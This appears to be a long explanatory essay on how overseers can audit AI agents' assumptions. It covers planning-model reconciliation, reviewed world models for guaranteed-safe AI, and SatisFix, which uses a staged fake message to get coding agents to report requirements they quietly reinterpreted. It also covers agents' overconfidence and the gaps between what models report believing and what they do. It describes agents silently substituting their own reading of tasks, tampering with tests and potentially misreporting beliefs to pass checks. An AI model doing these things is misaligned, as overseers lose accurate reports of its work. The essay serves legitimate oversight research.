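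These results are encouraging evidence that people can follow this kind of explanation, but they don't show whether people would catch a mistake. After a minimal explanation or a full list of differences, the right answer was always "optimal", so a participant who believed every such explanation would have scored perfectly. A third type of explanation, covering only the actions in the plan, sometimes couldn't prove the plan optimal, and participants generally noticed. Participants faced a 400-point penalty for approving an unworkable plan, but the experiment contained no such plan, and their trust grew in a robot that was never wrong.

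A robot can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what the commander expects. In the experiment, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and came with explanations averaging 2.5 edits. Plans that were optimal on the commander's old map had an average cost of 16 and needed no explanation. Participants asked for explanations of these expected plans less often, though still about a third of the time. Expected plans are also bad for auditing, because they give the overseer no reason to suspect that the robot's model differs from hers.

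### When the planner's model is the wrong one

Suppose the support company used a classical planner whose goal is "solved". Fixing the problem has the effect "solved" and an action cost of 10, while sending the discouraging message has an action cost of 1. The planner's model comes from old records that counted every closed ticket as a success, so it also lists "solved" as an effect of the message. In the overseer's model, the message only keeps the ticket closed.

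The planner chooses to send the message. In the overseer's model, that plan never reaches the goal, so the best plan is to fix the problem. The minimally complete explanation is one edit to the overseer's model, adding that sending the message solves the problem.

This is the assumed link, and software has found it without anyone knowing where to look. But the method presents it as a correction to the overseer's model. If she accepts it, the plan becomes optimal in her model, and both models contain the mistake. The explanation still counts as complete because the definition compares the two models only with each other, not with the world. If the overseer can instead reject the edit and remove the false effect from the planner's model, the planner has to search for a plan again.

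| | Overseer adopts the planner's effect | Overseer removes it from the planner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Do the models agree on the message? | Yes | Yes |
| Best plan in both models | Send the message (cost 1) | Fix the problem (cost 10) |
| Is the customer's problem solved? | No | Yes |

Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this in their 2017 paper, saying that the human may negotiate to update the robot's model, but their algorithms edit only the human's model. They also suggest that when nobody knows the truth, an explanation might have to cover several possible models and change through dialogue. The support company could sensibly treat each difference as a question for the next round of phone calls, and edit neither model until it has the answers.

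Comparing the two models cannot expose a mistake they share. The manager who chose closed tickets as the score presumably also thought that a closed ticket meant a solved problem. If that manager had been the overseer, the list of differences would have been empty.

### Planning models that language models write and people correct

Writing a planning model by hand takes a long time, which is one reason most agents don't have one. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write PDDL descriptions of 41 actions for a household robot, a delivery network and a tyre-changing task. Graduate students who knew PDDL then looked for errors and found 59, including 53 in the household model. Three were syntax errors, and the other 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. For example, GPT-4's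 description of picking up an object didn't account for something being stacked on top of it, although the planning model could already express stacking.

People could correct the model in ordinary English, for instance by pointing out that a mashed item can no longer be picked up, and GPT-4 would edit the PDDL. Fixing the 56 factual errors took 59 such messages. A classical planner using the corrected models then solved 95% of 27 household tasks and all 21 delivery tasks, while GPT-4 planning alone solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the delivery tasks. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the approach still has an advantage for oversight because a person corrects an action's description once and every later plan uses the correction.

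Preliminary tests in *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also give a good reason to leave the planning to a separate program. The tests showed that GPT-4 had learned the preconditions and effects of cooking steps but didn't necessarily apply them when it wrote a plan.

In Guan and colleagues' work, the remaining failures all came from errors in translating the user's instruction into a formal goal. The planner also sometimes did things like leaving an unused knife on a toaster, which satisfied every condition in the files because nobody had written down that knives don't belong there. Correcting the planner's descriptions of actions does not add the parts of the intended goal that people never stated.

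Experts had already found the errors, and the experiment tested whether GPT-4 could apply their corrections. It did not test whether people without PDDL training would find the errors in a plain-English version of the model. Later projects rely more on software to find errors. *SPAR* (2025), which generates planning models for aerial robots, lets a language model attempt corrections a limited number of times, and the researchers then fix any remaining errors by hand. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) describes a system that checks each action separately, then runs several classical planners on the assembled model and uses the results to refine it.

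Running a planner often exposes missing objects or inconsistent definitions, because they leave the planner with no solution. It would not expose the false effect in the support company's model, because the planner would still return a plan, and a very low-cost one.

*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) measured how many errors survive automatic repair. It used 12 standard planning models that earlier researchers had damaged by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects. Each came with test plans, some that should work and some that should fail at a given step. The table compares an older symbolic program with the two best language-model results, from GLM 5.2, which received only the damaged planning model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also received the test plans.

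| | Proposed repairs that were right | Injected errors repaired | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic program | 69% | 41% | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without the tests | 93% | 83% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the tests | 85% | 83% | 92% |

The symbolic program passed every test but repaired fewer than half of the errors. It looks for the smallest set of edits that satisfies the tests and picks arbitrarily among equally small sets, so passing the tests was a poor proxy for having a correct model. The language models did better because they could use the names of actions and facts as clues to what the modeller meant. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher left out one standard model whose names are deliberately misleading, and language models would probably do worse on it.

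Even the best systems missed about one in six injected errors. Nearly all the models compared were open-weight, so stronger closed models might miss fewer. But outside an experiment, nobody has a list of the errors, and someone has to know which plans should work before anyone can write the tests.

### Requiring a reviewed model before an AI acts

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want a model of this kind to become a condition for using powerful AI. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components:

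- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where the assumptions stay implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world and needs no model. A trained simulator that nobody can read is level 1. Level 3 is the closest to the auditing in this section. It consists of probabilistic causal models, possibly written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited.

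The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that provably meets the specification over n steps has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ probability of meeting it in reality. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that minimum is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000.

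People and societies may be too complicated to model this way. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection, and they doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. One of their answers is to have the model list things a person might do, without predicting which, and to require a proof that covers them all. This would help the support company, because if the model allows that an unhappy customer might either come back or give up, no verifier can prove that a closed ticket means a solved problem. But somebody has to think of including "give up", and if the list of possible behaviours is too broad, the verifier won't be able to approve any useful plan.

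They also argue that an AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be right, but an accurate model inside a neural network is no use to a reviewer who can't read it. Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

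People still have to review the assumptions once they are explicit. Guan and colleagues' household model had only 22 actions, but it contained 271 parameters and conditions. If a model of a company and its customers had 10,000 conditions, and each had a 99.9% chance of being right after review, about ten would still be wrong. A planner searches for the lowest-cost route to its goal, so it tends to choose plans that rely on errors that make the goal look easy to reach, such as a message that solves problems at a cost of 1. Missing side effects are worse, because a reviewer won't see them anywhere in the proof.

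The specification poses a similar problem. The highest level of specification that Dalrymple and colleagues describe would encode everything humans might want in every context. They note that Goodhart's law applies to proxies for a concept such as harm, and they recommend starting with narrow requirements, such as that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority, but says that they "remain challenging to construct". The main attempt to implement the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. It originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against such a model. In ARIA's *AI progress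 and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because general models were likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where it is easier to specify precisely what software should do than what would satisfy a customer. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit. The plan includes tools that would help with these audits by revealing hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

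Ammann suggests that in fields with uncertain causes, such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. But a model could be consistent and still wrongly predict that the discouraging message solves problems. The programme also plans to compare a model's predictions with observations while a system runs. This could reveal the error if the observations included phone calls to customers as well as ticket closures.

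## Coding agents asked to report where they reinterpreted a requirement

Most coding agents have no model file for an overseer to compare with her own. They read a task description, explore the code and settle many questions as they go, usually without telling anyone. For *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) interviewed developers who write detailed specifications for such agents, one of whom described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't".

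Wang and Zhang study specification satisficing, in which an agent considers doing what the task specifies but settles on something else for reasons of its own. (The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" in the 1950s for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.) Specification satisficing is harder to excuse than a choice made on a vague task, where the agent has to decide something. An agent that misread or forgot the requirement might write the same code, but that wouldn't be satisficing. The difference matters for auditing because an agent that considered the right option may be able to report it if someone asks.

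Wang and Zhang also distinguish satisficing from reward hacking. An agent that tampers with a test improves a result it can observe, whereas a satisficing agent can't observe whether its choice is right. The satisficing agent still relies on a kind of assumed link between meeting its own version of the requirement and giving people what they wanted.

### Four kinds of reason

Wang and Zhang sort the reasons into four types. The examples below are invented and based on the task "log every failed payment, with the customer's ID, within one second".

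| Type of reason | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | "Log" must mean "show on the staff screen", because that is where staff look |
| Narrowed scope | Logging card payments is enough, because nearly everyone pays by card |
| Lowered standard | Within a minute is close enough |
| Perceived conflict | Another requirement forbids storing customer data, so the ID has to go |

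None of these reasons is absurd, and the first might even be right. Asking the agent whether its work is correct therefore doesn't help much, because it has already accepted the reason and will probably say yes.

Wang and Zhang's example comes from cattrs, an open-source Python library that converts plain data into typed objects and back. The agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, was working on a task about "refine" that called for "preserving structured fields". It considered an implementation that would have met this requirement. It then adopted a private reading of the phrase, under which a different implementation also seemed acceptable, and built that one. The code failed two of 69 tests.

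Coding benchmarks generally count that as a failed task, but a person skimming the result would see something 97% finished. The test report would show her which two checks failed, but not that the agent had considered a correct option and decided against it, or which three words of the task it had reinterpreted.

### Two messages before the agent starts coding

Wang and Zhang's method, SatisFix, sends the agent two messages in a single interruption, after the agent has explored the task and before it writes the solution.

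1. The first presents itself as coming from the task's maintainers, who are willing to revise the task. It casts the agent as their adviser and asks which requirements the agent has decided it need not follow exactly as written, and why. It doesn't ask whether any of these choices is a mistake.
2. The second admits that the first message did not come from the maintainers, apologises, and states that the task has not changed. It then asks the agent to check each choice it reported against the task description.

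An agent defending its work admits a fault when it reports a departure from the task, but an agent advising the maintainers is doing its job. Wang and Zhang cite a 1978 experiment by the psychologists Richard Anderson and James Pichert. People read a story from one point of view, such as a burglar's, and recalled further details after switching to another, such as a home buyer's.

### How much it helped

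Wang and Zhang tested SatisFix mainly on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source projects, according to the research group Epoch AI. Over four runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, the unaided agent succeeded in 200 of 452 attempts (44.25%), the best of three rival self-correction methods in 209 (46.24%), and SatisFix in 227 (50.22%).

If the attempts were all independent, SatisFix's lead would be about 1.8 standard errors over the unaided agent and about 1.2 over the best rival, so neither lead is conclusive. The average across models is more convincing, because SatisFix raised the pass rate on DeepSWE by an average of 5.09 points over five language models. On a hard subset of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from past changes to real software, the average gain was 7.06 points. SatisFix adds two exchanges per task.

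The best evidence that the reports caused the gain comes from one run with GPT-5.6-Luna. In 61 of the 113 tasks, the agent reported at least one choice that counted as satisficing. On those tasks, SatisFix solved 55.7%, against 47.1% for the unaided agent. On the other 52, it solved 42.3%, against 40.9%. So most of the improvement came from tasks in which the agent reported such a choice.

### What the agents reported

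Two AI annotators, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, split each report into items and labelled those that described satisficing. One of the researchers settled their disagreements. The last two columns give pass rates for the tasks in which GPT-5.6-Luna reconsidered an item of that type.

| Type of reason | Items, GPT-5.6-Luna | Items, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Luna unaided | Luna with SatisFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
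| Intended reinterpretation | 36 | 77 | 49.2% | 53.1% |
| Narrowed scope | 22 | 95 | 40.8% | 42.1% |
| Lowered standard | 19 | 32 | 48.7% | 73.7% |
| Perceived conflict | 13 | 23 | 39.6% | 50.0% |
| Total | 90 | 227 | | |

The 90 and 227 items are statements that sounded like satisficing, and some may not be real cases. Wang and Zhang also counted items in which the agent was still undecided between a choice that met the requirement and one that didn't. They did not check whether each reported choice would have broken its requirement, and they point out that a report alone cannot show this.

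They did not count missed cases either, which would take an independent list of every satisficing choice the agents made. GPT-5.6-Luna failed 30 of the 52 tasks in which it reported no satisficing. Unreported satisficing may explain some of those failures, but so may bugs or misunderstandings of the task. SatisFix also prompts the agent only once, so it can't catch choices the agent makes after it starts coding. An overseer therefore can't take a short list in a report to mean that the agent reinterpreted little. AI monitors that look for undisclosed choices don't depend on the agent's own account.

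Once a choice was in the report, the agent nearly always reconsidered it. GPT-5.6-Luna reconsidered all 90 items and DeepSeek V4 Flash 226 of 227. GPT-5.6-Luna improved most in cases of lowered standards, though this result rests on only 19 tasks. This may be because rereading the task is enough to settle such cases, as when the task says one second and the agent planned for a minute. Rereading helps less when the agent has reinterpreted a phrase, because it may read the phrase the same way again.

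More reporting did not always mean better code. On the 68 tasks in which DeepSeek V4 Flash reconsidered one or two items, SatisFix solved 67.6% and the unaided agent 51.1%. On the 36 tasks in which it reconsidered three or more, SatisFix solved 44.4% and the unaided agent 54.2%. These tasks were apparently no harder, since the unaided agent did slightly better on them than on the others. Wang and Zhang suggest that reconsidering many choices at once helped less because the agent had built its plan on them.

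### How the wording of the question changes the answer

To find out which parts of SatisFix mattered, Wang and Zhang removed them one at a time. Without the adviser role, the pass rate with GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 49.6% to 43.4%, about the level of the unaided agent. Part of the gain remained without the second message, possibly because writing the report was enough to bring the choices back to the agent's attention.

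The results suggest that the same agent, with the same task and doubts, benefits from a question only when the question makes reporting useful to its assigned role. But each version ran only once, and the drop from 49.6% to 43.4% is seven tasks out of 113, so chance alone could explain a good part of it.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents estimate whether patches written by the same underlying model were correct. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% of the patches were correct. Asking the agents to find bugs, rather than to judge whether the patch was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points across the three models tested.

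In one case, a one-line patch was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had thought the line looked plausible and given the patch an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs had followed the data further, noticed that a later step would still drop the identifier, and given the patch a 25% chance.

Kaddour and colleagues also found that, with GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding prompt lowered the estimates by 12 points on bad patches and 11 points on good ones, so the estimates fell without getting better at distinguishing the two. The drops were 18 and 5 points with Gemini 3 Pro, and 16 and 8 with Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests the prompt did help those models tell bad patches from good, though neither difference was statistically significant. Asking agents about reinterpreted requirements could likewise produce more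 admissions without making them more accurate. A question that doubles the number of admissions is an improvement only if the additional ones are true, and nobody has tested that for SatisFix.

### An offer that isn't real

The maintainers in the first message don't exist, and nobody intends to revise the task. Wang and Zhang defend this deception partly by pointing out that SatisFix corrects it in the next message, but they did not measure whether it changes how the agent treats later messages. An agent that has just been told one instruction was fake might reasonably discount the next one. The method could also stop working if future models learn to recognise the first message.

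A software team could avoid both problems by making the offer genuine. It would send the agent's report to the people who wrote the task, who would decide whether to change the text or the plan. With GPT-5.6-Luna, they would read fewer than one satisficing item per task on average.

Involving them would also correct a more basic weakness: SatisFix treats the task description as the standard, even though the description is an incomplete account of what people want. If staff really do look only at the screen, an agent that showed failed payments there would serve them better than one that followed the text, but SatisFix would push it back towards the log. And if two requirements truly conflict, rereading them can't resolve the conflict, so somebody has to choose. Currently, the agent writes the report and acts on it without consulting anyone, so the overseer gets better code on average but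 doesn't learn what the agent assumed unless she asks to see the report.

### Hidden tests as a proxy for what users want

All of these pass rates come from tests that the agent can't see, which are a better guide than the agent's own opinion but still a proxy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. That estimate accounts for the reviewers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

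Some of these rejections concern style, but tests also miss explicit requirements. *SWE-Gate* (2026) adds a second set of tests for the constraints that accompany each task. Of 644 patches that fixed the stated problem, 221 broke a constraint. An agent trained or judged on ordinary tests is not penalised for breaking such a constraint. *TestJack* (2026) gives this and instructions to keep changes small as reasons why agents may recognise an implicit requirement and still skip it.

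Tests can also reject correct work. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Some had tests that required details the task never mentioned, so code based on a sensible reading of the requirement could fail. Wang and Zhang used a corrected version of that benchmark, and DeepSWE's hand-written tests check the program's behavior without requiring a particular implementation. Their results are probably sound as a measure of passing tests. But the pass rate could also understate the benefit to users, because it would not change if SatisFix restored a requirement that no test covers.

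### Tools that list hidden assumptions

Satisficing departs from something the task says, but other tools look for assumptions about what the task leaves open. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) calls an assumption implicit if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also have satisfied the request but made the program behave differently. For example, if a developer asks for a login system without saying how to store passwords, a model might scramble them with MD5, an old method that attackers can easily break, and the code would still pass every functional test.

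Wu's tool gives a language model the request and the finished code, and has it list each decision that the request didn't require, along with a realistic alternative to each. The developer can then confirm or change each decision. On 180 short programming tasks with 676 known assumptions, the best combination of open models reached an F1 score of 0.82 for identifying the right kind of decision and 0.66 for identifying the specific decision. GPT-4o wrote the reference list, and developers checked only 30 of the tasks, so the scores mostly measure agreement with another model.

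The prompt's wording also affected the score. In a pilot on those 30 tasks, asking for a list of assumptions scored 0.41. Asking the model what it would have wanted to clarify scored 0.37, because the questions it produced were hypothetical. A prompt that made the model start by reasoning about the actual code scored 0.59.

The lists can also be unfaithful. One said that login sessions expired after an hour, although the code contained no expiry at all. A developer can catch such an error by inspecting the code, but it is harder to check a reason that existed only in an agent's deliberations. The same difficulty arises when researchers train models to report on their own behaviour. Changing an assumption can also be difficult. When Wu's tool rewrote only the lines linked to one revised assumption, the program failed to compile in 17% of cases, mainly because other assumptions depended on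 the replaced lines. DeepSeek V4 Flash may have had a similar problem when it reconsidered three or more choices at once.

An analyst can start even earlier, with the requirement itself. Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, define the hidden assumptions of a requirement R as

A(R) = W(R) \ E(R)

where W(R) is everything a competent software architect would need to assume to implement R correctly, and E(R) is the part that R states. Their system picks out words that seem underspecified, has a language model spell out what each might conceal, and offers the analyst several possible answers. In "the system shall process user requests quickly", it might propose that "quickly" means within 200 milliseconds with 1,000 people using the system. The analyst confirms or corrects this, and the system rewrites the requirement.

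On a set of 312 requirements with 847 labelled assumptions, the system scored an F1 of 0.79, against 0.46 for a program that looks up vague words in a list. A language model drafted the labels, and a loose overlap in wording counted as a match. Singh and colleagues' examples also show how much guessing is involved, because "quickly" means 200 milliseconds in one, half a second in another and two seconds in a third. The tool works on requirements before anyone has built anything, so it can only suggest what someone might assume. It would probably do little for the support company, because the phrase that began its trouble, "the ticket stays closed", was clear.

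An agent can also ask about requirements before it starts. In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents question a simulated client about 100 incomplete requests based on real freelance jobs, then build the software without further help. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, but its software passed every test in only 67 of the 100 jobs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a single failed test fails the whole job. Even so, an agent can describe a requirement well and still deliver something else, and a conversation that ends before coding starts can't reveal requirements the agent reinterprets while coding.

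## Comparing what agents say they believe with what their choices imply

An overseer can compare what an agent says it assumes with what it does. If the agent takes a risk, anyone who knows the stakes can work out how likely success must be for the risk to make sense. That probability is the agent's revealed belief, and it may differ from the belief the agent reports.

### The belief behind a single choice

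Suppose the support company adds a reviewing agent that either signs off each closed ticket or has someone phone the customer. The company tells the reviewer that signing off an unsolved problem is nine times as bad as phoning about a solved one. If p is the chance that the problem is solved, the expected loss is 9(1 − p) from signing off and p from phoning. Signing off has the lower expected loss only if 9(1 − p) < p, which means p must be above 90%.

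Now suppose the reviewer reports a 60% chance that the problem is solved, and signs the ticket off. By its own estimate, signing off has an expected cost of 3.6 and phoning has an expected cost of 0.6, so the choice is inconsistent with the report, the stated costs or both. The reviewer might really be acting on a belief of 95%. It might mean the 60% but treat a wrong sign-off as less than 1.5 times as costly as a needless call, perhaps because its score rewards sign-offs. Or it might not be weighing probabilities against costs at all.

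One choice can't separate these explanations, but varying the stated severity of the mistakes helps. A reviewer that is 60% sure signing off is right and follows its instructions would sign off if the two mistakes were equally bad, and phone if a wrong sign-off were twice as bad. If it still signs off when a wrong sign-off is 100 times as bad, it is either more than 99% sure or ignoring the stated severity.

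### Whether choices give away more than reports

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests that don't require knowing the model's preferences. The tests assume only that those preferences depend on the action and the truth, not on other details of the case, because preferences that could change with every detail would explain any behaviour.

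In a set of medical tasks, GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout read summaries of patients who might have heart disease or diabetes, and of simulated children with a fever or persistent crying. Each model stated the probability of illness in one conversation and chose in a separate one whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions.

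One test is whether the reported probability reflects all the information the model has about whether a patient is ill. If it does, adding the model's diagnosis should not improve a prediction of who is ill. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 20 of them as ill. If those 20 turn out to be ill more often than the other 80, the model used information in its diagnoses that it left out of its reported probabilities.

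All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though mostly by small amounts. Adding the model's choice to its reported probability reduced the prediction error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. (The margins of error for DeepSeek and minimal-reasoning GPT-5 include zero.)

A model can fail without hiding anything. If its reports vary at random around a steady belief, its choices will carry extra information because they are a second measurement of that belief.

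The other test is whether choices move in the right direction as the reported probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six showed neither a clear trend nor a reversal, and Llama's choices on the fever task moved in the wrong direction.

Yamin and colleagues prove that these two tests capture everything that outputs can show about a reported belief when the agent's preferences are unknown. A model that passes both behaves like some roughly rational decision maker who holds the beliefs the model reports. The model itself may not hold them, because a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass, for instance by choosing actions that fit its false reports.

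They also checked whether the reported probabilities were consistent. For example, the overall chance of diabetes should equal the average of the chances for patients who exercise and patients who don't, weighted by how common each group is. The probabilities were often far from consistent, even for some models that had done well on the other tests. An agent can apparently act on what it says it believes even when those beliefs are inconsistent.

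### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) allow for noise by treating every answer, including a reported probability, as an imperfect sign of an underlying belief. They ask whether a single number for each case can predict everything the model says and does about that case.

They used three kinds of case: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. For each of 500 cases of each kind, a model gave three judgements of probability and made 13 decisions. Twelve of the decisions stated the stakes in one of three equivalent ways. For kidney disease, the three versions might be:

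- order the test if the chance of disease is above 10%
- a missed case costs nine times as much as a needless test
- ordering the test is a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise.

A model that simply minimises expected losses should order the test above 10% in every version.

Smolin and Wilder then used the probability judgements to predict the decisions, and vice versa. For the most capable models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ranked cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two underlying numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

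For the best models, one plainly stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. An overseer could therefore learn most of what can be learned about such a model's belief by asking it for a percentage, at least on one-off decisions like these.

The study also helps explain why a model's reported belief and its choice might conflict. Smolin and Wilder estimated how high a model's belief had to be before it was more likely to act than not, and compared that with the threshold in its instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructions. Weaker models acted at different thresholds depending on the wording, and often needed a higher belief to place a bet than to take the same risk described another way. A weak reviewer that reports 60% and signs off may therefore have a steady belief but be bad at weighing the possible mistakes as instructed.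 But no instructed threshold was above 33%, so the study doesn't show how well even strong models handle a case like the reviewer's, in which acting wrongly is the worse mistake.

The belief also depends on which copy of the model answers. In another experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about the same case several times and gave several separate probability reports after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the reports on a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. An overseer who asks a fresh copy of an agent what it believes may therefore get a belief that the copy that acted never had. But asking the copy that is about to act could change what it does, which is why Yamin and colleagues asked about beliefs and choices in separate conversations.

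### Beliefs read from inside the model

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for beliefs in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The model, OpenAI's small open-weight gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At every step it saw the whole map, reasoned, and chose one of four directions. The main analysis covers 3,194 of these decisions.

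To estimate the model's beliefs, the researchers trained small programs called probes to decode its position, whether it held the key, and whether the door was open from its activations. They also inferred from the model's moves how much it seemed to value being in each position. The belief–action gap is the expected value of the best move, given the decoded belief, minus that of the move the model made.

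The model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better when it reasoned first. The average gap was 0.467 when it had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The probes suggest that reasoning left the model with a vaguer idea of where it was, so a clearer sense of location doesn't seem to explain the smaller gap. On positions they hadn't seen in training, the probes placed the model within one step of its true location 95.5% of the time before it reasoned and 60.8% afterwards.

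The size of the gap is doubtful because it depends on the inferred values, which predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards. Guessing would predict 25%. The measured gap may therefore result more from poorly inferred values than from the model itself.

The model's own reports give better evidence, because they don't depend on the inferred values. Okcu and colleagues checked which move the model preferred at points during its reasoning and asked it about its surroundings. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of six answers about the current state switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. These three cases are only an illustration, but they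 show that an accurate report doesn't guarantee a sensible action.

### Where the three studies agree

| | Yamin and colleagues | Smolin and Wilder | Okcu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the belief comes from | One reported probability | A number fitted to many answers | Probes, with reports as a separate check |
| What they assume about preferences | Very little | The prompt states the stakes for 12 of 13 decisions | The model's moves reveal them |
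| Main finding | Choices contain information that reports omit | One number predicts most of what strong models do | Correct information often doesn't determine the move |

All three studies find that reported or decoded beliefs are informative but don't fully account for behaviour. In the two that compared several models, the strongest models were the most consistent. Smolin and Wilder repeated the check for omitted information, using their fitted number instead of a single report, and found little omitted information in capable models. This suggests that noisy reports caused some of the failures Yamin and colleagues found.

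Okcu and colleagues' results are less encouraging, but they come from one small model. Their task also required a sequence of moves, while the other two studies used single decisions. Smolin and Wilder list longer tasks as future work, and these are the tasks overseers have most reason to care about.

The beliefs in these studies mostly concern facts, such as whether a patient is ill. An assumed link is a belief about what depends on what, which a single probability can't express. A reviewer that says 90% of closed tickets are solved might understand why customers reopen tickets, or it might have seen the figure in old records. An overseer has to see what the reviewer does when something changes to tell the difference.

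### Recovering a causal model from decisions

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, and that an observer can recover the model from the agent's decisions.

For example, suppose a wrong sign-off is now four times as bad as a needless call, so the reviewer should sign off a ticket only if the probability that it was solved is above 80%. In the company's old records, 90% of closed tickets were solved, but the figure would have been 72% without the reopen button. A reviewer with the right causal graph signs off closed tickets in normal conditions and phones customers once it learns that the button is gone. A reviewer that has learned only that closed tickets are usually solved signs them off in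 both situations, so it makes bad decisions after the change. An agent that still decides well after the change therefore can't be relying on the correlation alone.

The proof turns this into a way of measuring what the agent has learned. Compared with phoning, signing off gains 1 if the problem is solved and loses 4 if it isn't. If the reviewer puts the chance of a solved problem at p when there is no button, the expected gain from signing off is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. An auditor now presents tickets from a mixture. With probability q a ticket comes from a group without the button, and otherwise it comes from a group in which every problem is solved. The reviewer knows q but not which group the ticket belongs to, so its expected gain from signing off is

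q(5p − 4) + (1 − q)

The auditor raises q until the reviewer switches from signing off to phoning. At that point the expression equals zero, which gives q = 1 / (5(1 − p)). A switch at q = 0.714 means that p is 0.72, so the auditor has learned what the reviewer expects to happen without the button, although the reviewer never stated a probability. (If it never switches, p is at least 0.8, and the auditor would mix in unsolved tickets instead.)

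Repeating this for other variables reveals the graph. The auditor holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of them, and uses the agent's decisions to find out whether the probabilities of the other change. If they do, the graph has an arrow between the two. The auditor starts with the variables that directly affect the agent's utility (the quantity it tries to maximise), then works backwards through their causes. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the theorem in the same way: an agent that reliably controls an outcome must know how the outcome's causes affect it, and how earlier causes affect those.

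The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may omit weak arrows, which matters for auditing because a rarely used route to a high score could look like a weak arrow and be missed.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The agent does well under every mixture of "local" interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing its value or reversing it.
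- The agent knows which change has happened. (Richens and Everitt point out that an agent which copes without this information would also cope with it, so the theorem covers such agents too.)
- The agent's decision doesn't affect anything else that influences its utility.
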